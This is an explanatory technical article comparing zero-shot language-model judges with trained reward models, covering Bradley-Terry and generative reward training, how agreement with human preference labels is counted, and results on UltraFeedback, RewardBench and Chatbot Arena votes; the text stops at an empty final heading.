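# Zero-shot language-model judges and trained reward models: why they differ in agreement with human preferences, and on which tasks

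## What are a zero-shot judge and a trained reward model, and how is their agreement with people measured?

Zero-shot judges and trained reward models both automatically predict which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. Companies that build chatbots need these predictions in very large numbers to compare and train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT, a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Systematic errors in the scores can therefore affect how the chatbot responds.

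A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the preferred response. A zero-shot judge is an off-the-shelf language model prompted to pick the better response, with no training on the preference labels and no labelled examples in the prompt. A trained reward model is one whose weights developers have fitted to preference pairs so that it predicts the preferred response. As Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, strong chat models have often gone through RLHF, so a zero-shot judge may already have learned from people's preferences, though not from the labels it has to predict.

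### One preference pair, followed through each method

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example of a response pair. The user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The authors count A as better because the user asked for two species and B names three.

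The zero-shot judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Its prompt contains the question, the two responses and a set of instructions. The model must act as an impartial judge, choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must also avoid letting order or length affect the result, explain its choice briefly, and give its verdict as a single letter in a fixed format. In its output, the model rates the responses as equal on relevance and creativity, and favours B on the other four criteria for being fuller or more specific. It notes that B names more than two species, credits B for this, and gives B as its verdict.

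Chain-of-thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its verdict. A judge can also skip this step, and the researcher then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A and B as its next word. Either way, the prompt contains both responses, one after the other, which can lead to position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases.

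A Bradley-Terry reward model, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952, never receives the two responses together. It reads the prompt x and one response y, and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into that number. The difference between two such numbers gives a probability:

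P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss by maximum likelihood, so the weights that minimise it make the observed labels as probable as possible.

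Suppose that early in training the model gives A in the ocean pair a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.2. The probability that A wins is then σ(−0.8), or 0.31, and since the label says A, the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to raise A's score relative to B's. Once A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gives to the wrong response, so it falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score doesn't show whether a response is good or bad.

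The judge's criteria come from its prompt and its earlier training. A Bradley-Terry model has no written criteria. If labellers regularly prefer responses that stick to the number asked for, the model can learn to score those responses higher without anyone stating that preference as a rule.

A generative reward model is trained like other reward models but gives its verdict as text, as a judge does, with or without written reasoning first. In the simplest version that Mahan and colleagues tried, the model receives a judge-style prompt and learns to produce the labelled letter, with a loss of −log π(I | x, y₁, y₂), where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter I. In a longer version, the model first writes many chains of reasoning, and training then makes those that ended in the labelled verdict more likely and those that ended in the wrong verdict less likely. After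 this training, the same Llama model, with the same prompt, picked A for the ocean question. It wrote that A lacks depth, but that the user had asked for two species and B had named three.

Names in the literature overlap. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms, so a reader has to check whether a model was trained on preference labels. All these models can also output a probability along with a choice. Calibration is how well those probabilities match how often the model is right. A model can often pick the right winner and still be badly calibrated.

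### How AI came to write preference labels

Money was a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. This matters for training because random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, while a shared bias does not.

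The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model label 182,831 pairs for harmlessness. They presented each pair as a multiple-choice question with one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and used the relative probabilities of the two options as the label. The prompt also contained worked examples, so the model was not strictly a zero-shot judge. The paper includes an early comparison of prompted models with models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, using 438 test pairs that the researchers had written. From the trend across model sizes, they expected prompted models to become competitive above 52 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

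Half a year later, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This figure became a standard justification for using language models as judges, though it depends heavily on what one counts.

### What an agreement figure counts

Agreement is the share of preference pairs on which a model picks the labelled winner. With two options and no ties, random guessing would give 50%. The gap is the trained reward model's agreement minus the zero-shot judge's on the same pairs, in percentage points, so it is negative when the judge does better. For example, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on votes between pairs of AI-built websites. Given each site's code and a recording of a software agent using it, a trained reward model reached 70.2% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash,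 as a zero-shot judge, reached 69.1%, a gap of 1.1 points.

Measured agreement depends on how ties are counted. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with expert labellers 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. On the first round of questions, this exclusion removed 484 of 1,343 votes. When those cases are included and inconsistent verdicts count as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, and chance agreement falls to 33% because there are three possible answers.

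Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts also raises weak judges' scores more than strong judges'. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 83% of the time without ties. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, agreement was 64% and 54%, which widened the gap from four points to ten.

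Newer studies score agreement differently. Chi and colleagues run the judge with the responses in both orders and average the two results, so a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that store facts about their users, also ran both orders, gave half credit for a tie, and scored its judge on 291 pairs for which the annotators had a clear preference. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising inside chatbot responses, the human label itself may be a tie. The best single zero-shot judges scored about 48% to 50% there, which would be chance level with two options but is well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three.

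Most of these rules affect only the zero-shot judge. A Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't affect its scores, and two scores are almost never exactly equal. Counting the judge's inconsistent verdicts as errors widens the gap in agreement between the judge and the reward model, while dropping them usually narrows it. Agreement also depends on which pairs a study uses. In Zheng and colleagues' study, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% when the two responses came from models of similar quality to nearly 100% when the models were far apart in quality. No predictor can reach 100% on labels about which people disagree, and the highest agreement any predictor can reach is called the human ceiling.

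### Five things that studies call preference

Votes by users are the most direct kind of label. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Each voter had asked the question themselves, so they knew what they wanted, though not necessarily which answer was true.

Upvotes measure preference less directly. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs Reddit comments and labels the one with the higher score as preferred. Voters did not have to compare the two comments side by side, and the scores depend partly on who read the thread.

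Expert scores come from graders who rate each response on a scale. A researcher can turn two ratings into a preference pair by marking the higher-rated response as the winner, but then a 5 against a 2 yields the same label as a 4 against a 3. Experts can also choose between responses directly, as the 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, did in the 2023 study of GPT-4.

Other labels come from another AI model. UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets on which Mahan and colleagues trained their models, contains about 61,000 pairs labelled using GPT-4's ratings. Agreement with such labels measures agreement with people only indirectly, and a judge that resembles the labelling model may score higher for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

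Finally, a program can check correctness. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt in a set covering mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following. They checked the responses automatically and formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Treating these labels as preferences assumes that an expert would always prefer the correct response. User votes don't guarantee that the preferred response is correct. Lambert notes that the chosen response in a preference pair need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong. The website study similarly notes that a site can look good without working, or the reverse.

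A gap in agreement measured against one kind of label may not hold for another, because a trained reward model learns its labellers' habits as well as their good judgment. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers simply chose the more harmless response, which was often the evasive one, and the researchers suspected that reward models trained on those labels rewarded evasion. For later tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Both sets of labels were called "harmlessness", but a model that predicted the earlier set well would agree less with the later one.

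Even with one kind of label, whether the judge or the reward model is more accurate can depend on the task. On the program-checked pairs of Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 as a judge picked the correct mathematics answer 86% of the time, compared with 79% for Athene-RM-70B, a trained reward model. On one set of coding problems, the judge was right 54% of the time and the reward model 68%. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) accordingly treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target, not as the truth.

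### Three comparisons under one name

Studies that report a gap may be comparing quite different things. The cleanest design tests one base model with and without training on preference pairs. Mahan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and most of the trained versions did better on pairs like those in the training data. Since size and earlier training are the same on both sides, the difference measures what the labels and the training method added.

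Someone choosing a tool is more likely to compare a large zero-shot judge with a small trained model. Chi and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna with a nine-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 20,160 earlier votes. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight zero-shot judges did worse than one eight-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. The gap in such comparisons reflects both the larger model's general ability and what the smaller model has learned about these particular labels. Training may have helped even when the gap is near zero, by making up for a large difference in size.

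Researchers can also compare a trained model's agreement with people on in-distribution test pairs, which come from the same source as the training pairs, and out-of-distribution pairs, which come from a different source. A drop in agreement on the out-of-distribution pairs shows how far the learned preferences generalize. Because of this drop, a trained model can beat a zero-shot judge in-distribution but fall below it out-of-distribution, as the trained models of Mahan and colleagues did on some new data.

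A test can be in-distribution by source and still include work of a kind the reward model did not see in training. For example, the website votes came from the same platform as the reward model's training votes, but from a later period, when the competing models were building more advanced sites.

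## How large is the gap when both start from the same model?

Mahan and colleagues started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On in-distribution pairs, training raised agreement with the labels by about 6 percentage points for general instructions and about 25 for problems in mathematics, code and logic. The labels came from GPT-4 and answer keys, so neither figure measures agreement with people.

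The general instructions come from UltraFeedback. The problems come from UltraInteract, where a response can span several turns in which a model writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. On each dataset the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model, a generative reward model that outputs only the letter of the better response, and PairRM, a 2023 design that takes in both responses at once. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

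### Agreement on pairs like the training pairs

On UltraFeedback, the zero-shot judge picked the labelled winner 52.25% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it gave only a letter, and 67.75% when it reasoned first. The three trained models scored about 73% to 74%.

The closest comparison is between the letter-only reward model and the letter-only judge, which share a prompt and output format and differ only in training. Training added about 21 points. But asking the untrained model to reason first added 15.5 points without any labels, so the remaining 6 points are a better estimate of what a developer would lose by not training.

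On UltraInteract, the judge scored 68.8% with reasoning and the trained models scored about 94%, a gap of about 25 points. The trained models made about a fifth fewer errors than the judge on UltraFeedback and about four fifths fewer on UltraInteract.

The untrained judge's scores come from a majority vote over 32 sampled verdicts. For a trained judge in the same experiment, voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 4.6 on UltraInteract over a single verdict. If voting helps the untrained judge as much, the gap would be wider with only one verdict per pair.

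In their abstract, Mahan and colleagues put the shortfall of zero-shot judges at "9-36%", which is easy to mistake for percentage points. It appears to be a relative figure, the difference divided by the judge's own score:

- UltraFeedback: (73.9 − 67.75) / 67.75 = 0.09, from a difference of about 6 points
- UltraInteract: (94 − 68.8) / 68.8 = 0.37, from a difference of about 25 points

The 36% must be a relative gain, because adding 36 points to 68.8% would give 104.8%. The 94% is approximate, and a score of 93.6% would be a 36% gain over 68.8%. The abstract's other comparison on in-distribution pairs also fits if the gains are relative. The researchers report gains of 9% to 31% for their trained judges over the untrained one, and a judge trained with one of their methods, STaR-DPO, scored 90.2% on UltraInteract, which is 31% higher than 68.8%.

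### GPT-4 and answer keys supplied the labels

For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. In the common two-response version of the dataset, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score is the winner and a random one of the other three is the loser. The 61,000 pairs in the Llama experiment, roughly one per instruction, are consistent with that version.

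The losing response in each pair is picked at random, so in some pairs GPT-4 rated it almost as highly as the winner, and no model can predict those labels reliably. This may be why such different training methods all reached only 73% to 74%. The base model's size could also be the limit.

The 6-point gap therefore measures how much better Llama predicts GPT-4's ratings after training on them. GPT-4's ratings are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human ones. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three student annotators on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators more on reasoning problems, where an expert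 who checked the answers agreed more with the annotators than with GPT-4.

The labels in UltraInteract mark which response is correct, not which one someone preferred. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built the dataset from 12 existing datasets of problems with known answers. It has about 220,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark for reward models, lists correctness checks and language-model judgments alongside human rankings as normal sources of training labels.

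The experiment still isolates the effect of training. Llama was capable of predicting these labels much better than it did when prompted, and training on them was enough to bring out that ability. This is true whether the labels record GPT-4's preferences or the right answer to an equation. The experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be on human choices. GPT-4 applied one scoring guide throughout, which may make its labels easier to learn than labels from many people. But human preferences may be further from what Llama picks without this training, which would leave more for training to add.

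Another result from Cui and colleagues suggests that it matters a good deal who supplied the labels, since adding human labels improved agreement mainly on pairs from the same sources. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets labelled by people, where its agreement with the human labels averaged 66.8%. They then added human-labelled training pairs from three of the four sources. Agreement rose by 7.2 points on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, by 5.3 on the Reddit upvotes in the Stanford dataset, and by 4.3 on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It rose by only 0.1 on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the one source from which they added no training pairs.

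### On RewardBench, the untrained judge often did better

On RewardBench's reasoning category, the untrained judge scored 76.6%. After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model scored below 50%, which is worse than chance and more than 26 points below the judge. The letter-only reward model did best of the three models trained without reasoning, at 70.8%, but was still 5.8 points below the judge. On the other RewardBench categories, the untrained judge had the highest agreement of any model in the comparison, at 78.0%.

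A score below 50% means that whatever the model had learned to reward was more common in the wrong responses. One possible cause is how Yuan and colleagues built UltraInteract. They chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve and drew the correct and incorrect responses from different models. When correct responses were hard to get, they switched to the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, and if that failed too, they showed the model the official solution. A reward model could therefore do well on UltraInteract by recognizing the style of a stronger model, or of a response written with access to the solution, without checking the mathematics. In other datasets, that style might be unrelated to correctness or more common in wrong responses. Yuan and colleagues blocked one such shortcut by removing responses with invalid Python syntax, but Mahan and colleagues did not test whether others remained.

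The dataset alone does not doom a reward model to this result. When Yuan and colleagues trained one on UltraInteract only, it scored 73.4% on RewardBench's reasoning category. Their setup differed in two ways that may matter. They started from a Mistral model that they had already fine-tuned on correct solutions, and they added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

extra loss = −log σ(r(x, y_correct)) − log σ(−r(x, y_incorrect))

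The extra terms push the score of a correct response above zero and that of an incorrect one below zero, which the ordinary loss does not do. In a version trained on a wider mix of data, removing these terms lowered agreement on reasoning from 87.0% to 77.5%.

Broader training data also helped. Adding UltraFeedback to UltraInteract raised the Mistral-based model's reasoning score from 73.4% to 81.7%. The Bradley-Terry model's collapse in the Llama experiment therefore seems to show the risk of training on one narrow source, rather than how reward models typically perform.

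Training on UltraFeedback, which covers a wider range of instructions, did less harm. The letter-only reward model scored 78.9% on RewardBench overall, ahead of PairRM and the Bradley-Terry model, which were also trained without reasoning. Mahan and colleagues give the untrained judge with reasoning a score of 75.18% in one place and 77.8% in another, so the letter-only model led it by either 3.7 or 1.1 points.

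### Training the judge to reason

Mahan and colleagues trained the judge itself, partly because it had done well on new data without training. They kept its prompt and, in most versions, its written reasoning.

Answer-token training, which produced the letter-only reward model, is closer to Bradley-Terry training than it looks, as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *GRAM*. Let z_A and z_B be the raw scores that the language model gives to the letters A and B before it turns them into probabilities. If A and B are the only options, the probability of A is σ(z_A − z_B), and the loss when A is the labelled winner is

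loss = −log σ(z_A − z_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with z in place of r. Unlike with r, the model computes z_A and z_B from the instructions and both responses together, using the layer it already uses to predict words. The answer-token model can therefore build on whatever ability the base model had to compare responses.

STaR-SFT trains the reasoning too. The name joins the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from 2022, to supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce example texts. It works as follows:

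1. The researchers split the training pairs into three equal parts.
2. The judge writes reasoning and a verdict for the pairs in the first part.
3. The researchers discard every judgment with the wrong verdict and train the model to reproduce the rest, reasoning included.
4. The updated model repeats the process on the second part, and then on the third.

STaR-DPO uses the wrong judgments as well. It relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. Here each pair consists of two judgments of the same two responses, one that reached the labelled verdict and one that did not. The loss is

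loss = −log σ(β log[π(right) / π_ref(right)] − β log[π(wrong) / π_ref(wrong)])

where π(right) is the probability that the model gives to the whole of the right judgment, reasoning and verdict together, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy of the model. The constant β, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. When training starts from the reference copy, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right judgment and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.22.

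In rationalization, a model receives the two responses and the label showing which one won, then writes an explanation of why the winner is better. The judge trains on that explanation followed by the verdict, but at test time it has to produce both without the label.

The table shows percentage agreement after the first, second and third rounds of training, using a majority vote over 32 verdicts. The RewardBench columns cover all of the benchmark's categories.

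| Method | UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| STaR-SFT | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 | 75.0, 79.2, 80.1 | 74.2, 74.5, 72.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 71.3, 73.0, 73.6 | 81.3, 81.9, 82.6 | 86.5, 88.4, 90.2 | 78.0, 79.9, 79.2 |
| Rationalization | 73.1, 73.6, 73.2 | 75.8, 71.9, 69.5 | 85.1, 88.6, 90.8 | 68.6, 61.4, 58.2 |

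STaR-DPO was the only method that improved on the untrained judge in all four columns. In their main results, Mahan and colleagues report slightly different figures for it after training on UltraFeedback: 73.9% on held-out pairs and 81.9% on RewardBench. It matched the Bradley-Terry model on the held-out pairs. Much of its advantage on RewardBench came from the safety category, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for PairRM, the best of the models trained without reasoning.

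After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored 90.2% on held-out pairs, about four points below the Bradley-Terry model. But on RewardBench's reasoning category, where the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance, STaR-DPO reached 87.2%, 10.6 points above the untrained judge. On the other categories it scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained judge, so its gain over that judge on the whole benchmark was only a point or two.

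STaR-SFT, by contrast, left agreement on UltraFeedback unchanged. One likely reason is that its filter checks only the letter of the final verdict. With two options, poor reasoning often reaches the right verdict by luck, and training then reinforces it along with the good reasoning. Most judgments that pass the filter also come from pairs the judge already gets right, so training on them corrects little.

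DPO can use a preference pair only if the judge has reached both verdicts on it, so training concentrates on pairs where the judge's verdict varies. Whatever the right and wrong judgments have in common also largely cancels out. In the earlier example about ocean animals, either verdict could come with the remark that "Dolphin and shark" lacks depth. Training the judge to imitate a right judgment makes that remark more likely too, whereas DPO contrasts right and wrong judgments and so mainly strengthens the deciding point, the number of species.

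These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them separately. Imitation did help on UltraInteract, where it raised agreement from 68.8% to 80.1%, about half of STaR-DPO's gain. Perhaps correct verdicts there more often come from following the mathematics, whereas those on UltraFeedback may only happen to match GPT-4's preferences.

In-distribution agreement can be misleading, as the judge trained with rationalization shows. On held-out pairs it did about as well as STaR-DPO on both datasets. But its RewardBench score fell with every round, and after three rounds on UltraInteract it was 58.2%, almost 20 points below the untrained judge. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations used in training were unlike anything the judge would have written itself, so it could learn to produce them for familiar pairs, but its reasoning drifted away from what it had practised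 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 20 times as high as for STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO, which alone could have damaged the judge's general ability.

But another test supports their suspicion. When the researchers ran STaR-SFT entirely on reasoning written by GPT-4, agreement on UltraFeedback was 62.6%, five points lower than with no training. When they used GPT-4's reasoning only in the first round and the judge's own after that, agreement rose from 62.9% to 71.7% by the third round, and the RewardBench score rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. GPT-4 had also supplied the labels, so its reasoning should have suited them, but the smaller model still learned more when trained on its own reasoning.

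### Later experiments with the same starting model

In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with the same Llama model and 400,000 pairs from another collection of preference data. Their Bradley-Terry model scored higher than their answer-token model on held-out pairs (69.3% to 66.8%), but the answer-token model scored higher on RewardBench (80.0% to 74.1%). The pattern was the same with a smaller, three-billion-parameter Llama, where the Bradley-Terry model led by 68.3% to 65.3% on held-out pairs and the answer-token model led by 78.8% to 72.8% on RewardBench.

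Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting. A capable language model can easily learn to score each response directly, using features that happen to predict the label only in the training data. Putting instructions and two responses into one input makes the training task harder and more varied, which they think pushes the model to learn more general rules. They did not test the untrained Llama, so their results don't measure the gap, but they support the finding that a Bradley-Terry model can be more accurate than the alternative on familiar pairs but less accurate on new ones.

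They also varied the amount of data, this time with human labels. A reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons of summaries reached 56.5% agreement, while one trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. With a few thousand labels, a trained reward model may therefore agree with people less often than a good untrained judge does. But when Wang and colleagues first trained the model to write pairs of responses, which requires no preference labels, the same 5,000 comparisons were enough to reach 71.6%.

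*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat with newer models and human labels. The researchers trained judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, and tested them on pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using only those on which the annotators agreed. A judge that received only a prompt scored 68.2%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 74.5%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 77.7%. The gap is therefore 6.3 points after fine-tuning and 9.5 after reinforcement learning, a little larger than on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels.

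This comparison is harder to interpret than the Llama one. Chen and colleagues do not name the model behind the prompt-only judge, though it is presumably the same Qwen3, and they trained no Bradley-Terry model. Their training data also included HelpSteer3, so the test is weak evidence of how the fine-tuned judge would perform on new kinds of data. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 judgments written by a much larger Qwen model, after discarding any whose verdict did not match the dataset's label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's reasoning rather than from the labels.

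Their reinforcement learning, like STaR-DPO, uses wrong verdicts. The model judges each pair eight times, and training makes judgments that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and those that earn less than it less likely. The researchers chose pairs that the fine-tuned judge had got right between two and six times out of eight, so that most groups would contain both right and wrong verdicts.

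Rewarding the verdict alone raised agreement only from 74.5% to 75.1%, but it raised the rate of correct verdicts given for the wrong reasons from 10.8% to 22.5%. Multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's stated reasons matched a reference list raised agreement to 77.7% and cut the rate of correct verdicts for the wrong reasons to 4.6%. Another Qwen model wrote the reference reasons for the test, so that rate depends on an AI's account of why people chose as they did, but the agreement figures are based on the annotators' own choices.

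## Do stronger untrained judges still trail on everyday chat, mathematics and code?

Language models with four to eight billion parameters are weak judges, but a more capable model might predict people's choices well without being trained to. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with users' votes on everyday chat about as often as the best trained reward model that Frick and colleagues tested, and they did better on mathematics. Newer reward models, trained on far more data, score higher than 2025 judges on several other tasks, but still not on mathematics.

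### Users' votes in 2024

For their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that 20 popular models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then kept 16,038 of the remaining votes. They favoured models that had already gone through RLHF because they expected these to be harder for a reward model to tell apart. They excluded tie votes when scoring agreement.

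Athene-RM-70B had the highest agreement of the 13 trained reward models. Four of the nine researchers behind the benchmark had helped build Athene. The table compares Athene with two zero-shot judges and with a rule that always picks the longer response. The researchers tried two judge prompts, and the judges' figures come from the one that worked better overall for both.

| Votes (% agreement) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Athene-RM-70B | Longer response |
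|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 59.8 |
| Easy prompts | 68.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 59.2 |
| Hard prompts | 68.5 | 69.3 | 66.4 | 59.7 |
| Instruction following | 67.5 | 68.4 | 66.5 | 57.1 |
| Code | 67.7 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics | 72.6 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 57.5 |
| Shorter response won | 52.7 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 6.1 |
| English | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| Other languages | 67.6 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 58.0 |

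The judges lead by about one point on all votes, but each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so it is safer to treat the three models as tied. Even after training on preferences, five of the 13 reward models agreed with users less often than the length rule did.

Much of the gap between 67% and full agreement seems to come from noise in individual votes. When Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 models by GPT-4o's verdicts, the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the one from users' votes, where 1 would be a perfect match. Athene's ranking had a correlation of 0.93. The length rule's ranking had a correlation of only 0.34, so its 59.8% agreement is a poor guide to which models people like.

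Untrained judges have their clearest lead over trained reward models on mathematics, where GPT-4o is ahead by 4.0 points and Claude by 3.2. On code the lead is only about 1 point. The judges probably lead on mathematics because users tend to vote for the correct answer when there is one, so a judge that can solve the problem can predict the vote.

All three models did badly when the shorter response won. GPT-4o was close to chance on these pairs, and its overall score implies that it agreed with roughly 78% of the other votes. Most of the trained reward models scored between 45% and 57% on the same pairs, and three fell below 40%. Nemotron-4-340B scored highest, at 62.7%, but it agreed with only 59.3% of all votes. Users chose the longer response more than half the time, so a model that ignores length misses agreement it could easily gain by favoring longer responses.

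GPT-4o's lead over Athene comes from English prompts, which account for just over half of the votes. In the other languages combined, the two are level and Claude is slightly ahead. The three models are within 0.2 points of one another in Russian. In Chinese, Claude scored 67.0%, Athene 66.4% and GPT-4o 65.4%. Athene beat GPT-4o by 4.4 points in Korean and lost to it by 3.3 in German, but each of these languages has only a few hundred votes, so each score has a sampling error of two to three points. Some smaller reward models varied more across languages. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, agreed with 62.9% of votes in English and 57.2% in Chinese.

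### Answers that a program can check

For the second part of the benchmark, Frick and colleagues took questions from five standard tests. All 32 responses to a prompt came from the same model, so the two responses in a pair tend to share a style, which leaves fewer superficial clues to the right one. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, to remove very easy questions and those that a model had occasionally guessed correctly. They drew five pairs from each remaining prompt.

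| Test (% correct choices) | Claude 3.5 judge | Llama-3.1-70B judge | Athene-RM-70B | OffsetBias-RM-8B | Longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81 | 73 | 77 | 62 | 48 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 86 | 73 | 79 | 68 | 50 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63 | 56 | 59 | 55 | 48 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 54 | 58 | 68 | 74 | 31 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 58 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 52 |
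| Mean | 68 | 63 | 69 | 64 | 46 |

Claude beat every trained reward model on general knowledge and science, as well as on mathematics. It trailed Athene on precise instructions and code, and on code it was also 20 points behind OffsetBias, a much smaller reward model. Claude's leads and deficits against Athene cancel out, so their means are almost equal.

The gap on code may reflect a bias toward longer responses more than a difference in finding bugs. The length rule scored 31%, so the longer response was wrong in about 69% of pairs. A rule that always picked the shorter response would have beaten Claude by 15 points and matched Athene without checking any code. Frick and colleagues had asked the models to write comments explaining each part of their programs, which made the responses more varied but also longer. OffsetBias, the most accurate model here, was trained on data designed to counteract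 biases in evaluation. In users' votes on code, the length rule scored 61%, better than chance, and the judges matched Athene.

A judge can also test code by running it, which makes it less dependent on spotting bugs by reading. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model tools such as a code checker and a sandbox for running Python, and let it decide which to use. They report that this system consistently outperformed ordinary judges across several benchmarks.

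### A leaderboard lead that did not carry over

Trained reward models had looked much stronger than zero-shot judges on *RewardBench*, which pairs responses that differ for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compiles published scores on this benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a trained reward model, scored 93.8% overall, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o. Both scored about 96% on ordinary chat, but Skywork led by 15.3 points on harder chat, 9.5 on reasoning and 3.8 on safety.

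But on the Chatbot Arena votes, the same Skywork model agreed with users only 56.6% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the 13 trained reward models. It averaged 56% on the checkable answers. Overlap between its training data and the test may partly explain the difference. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 pairs from a later version of the data because the pairs overlapped with *RewardBench* prompts. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* suggests this because scores on the old and new versions matched less closely for other people's reward models than for the paper's own.

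### The position on RewardBench 2

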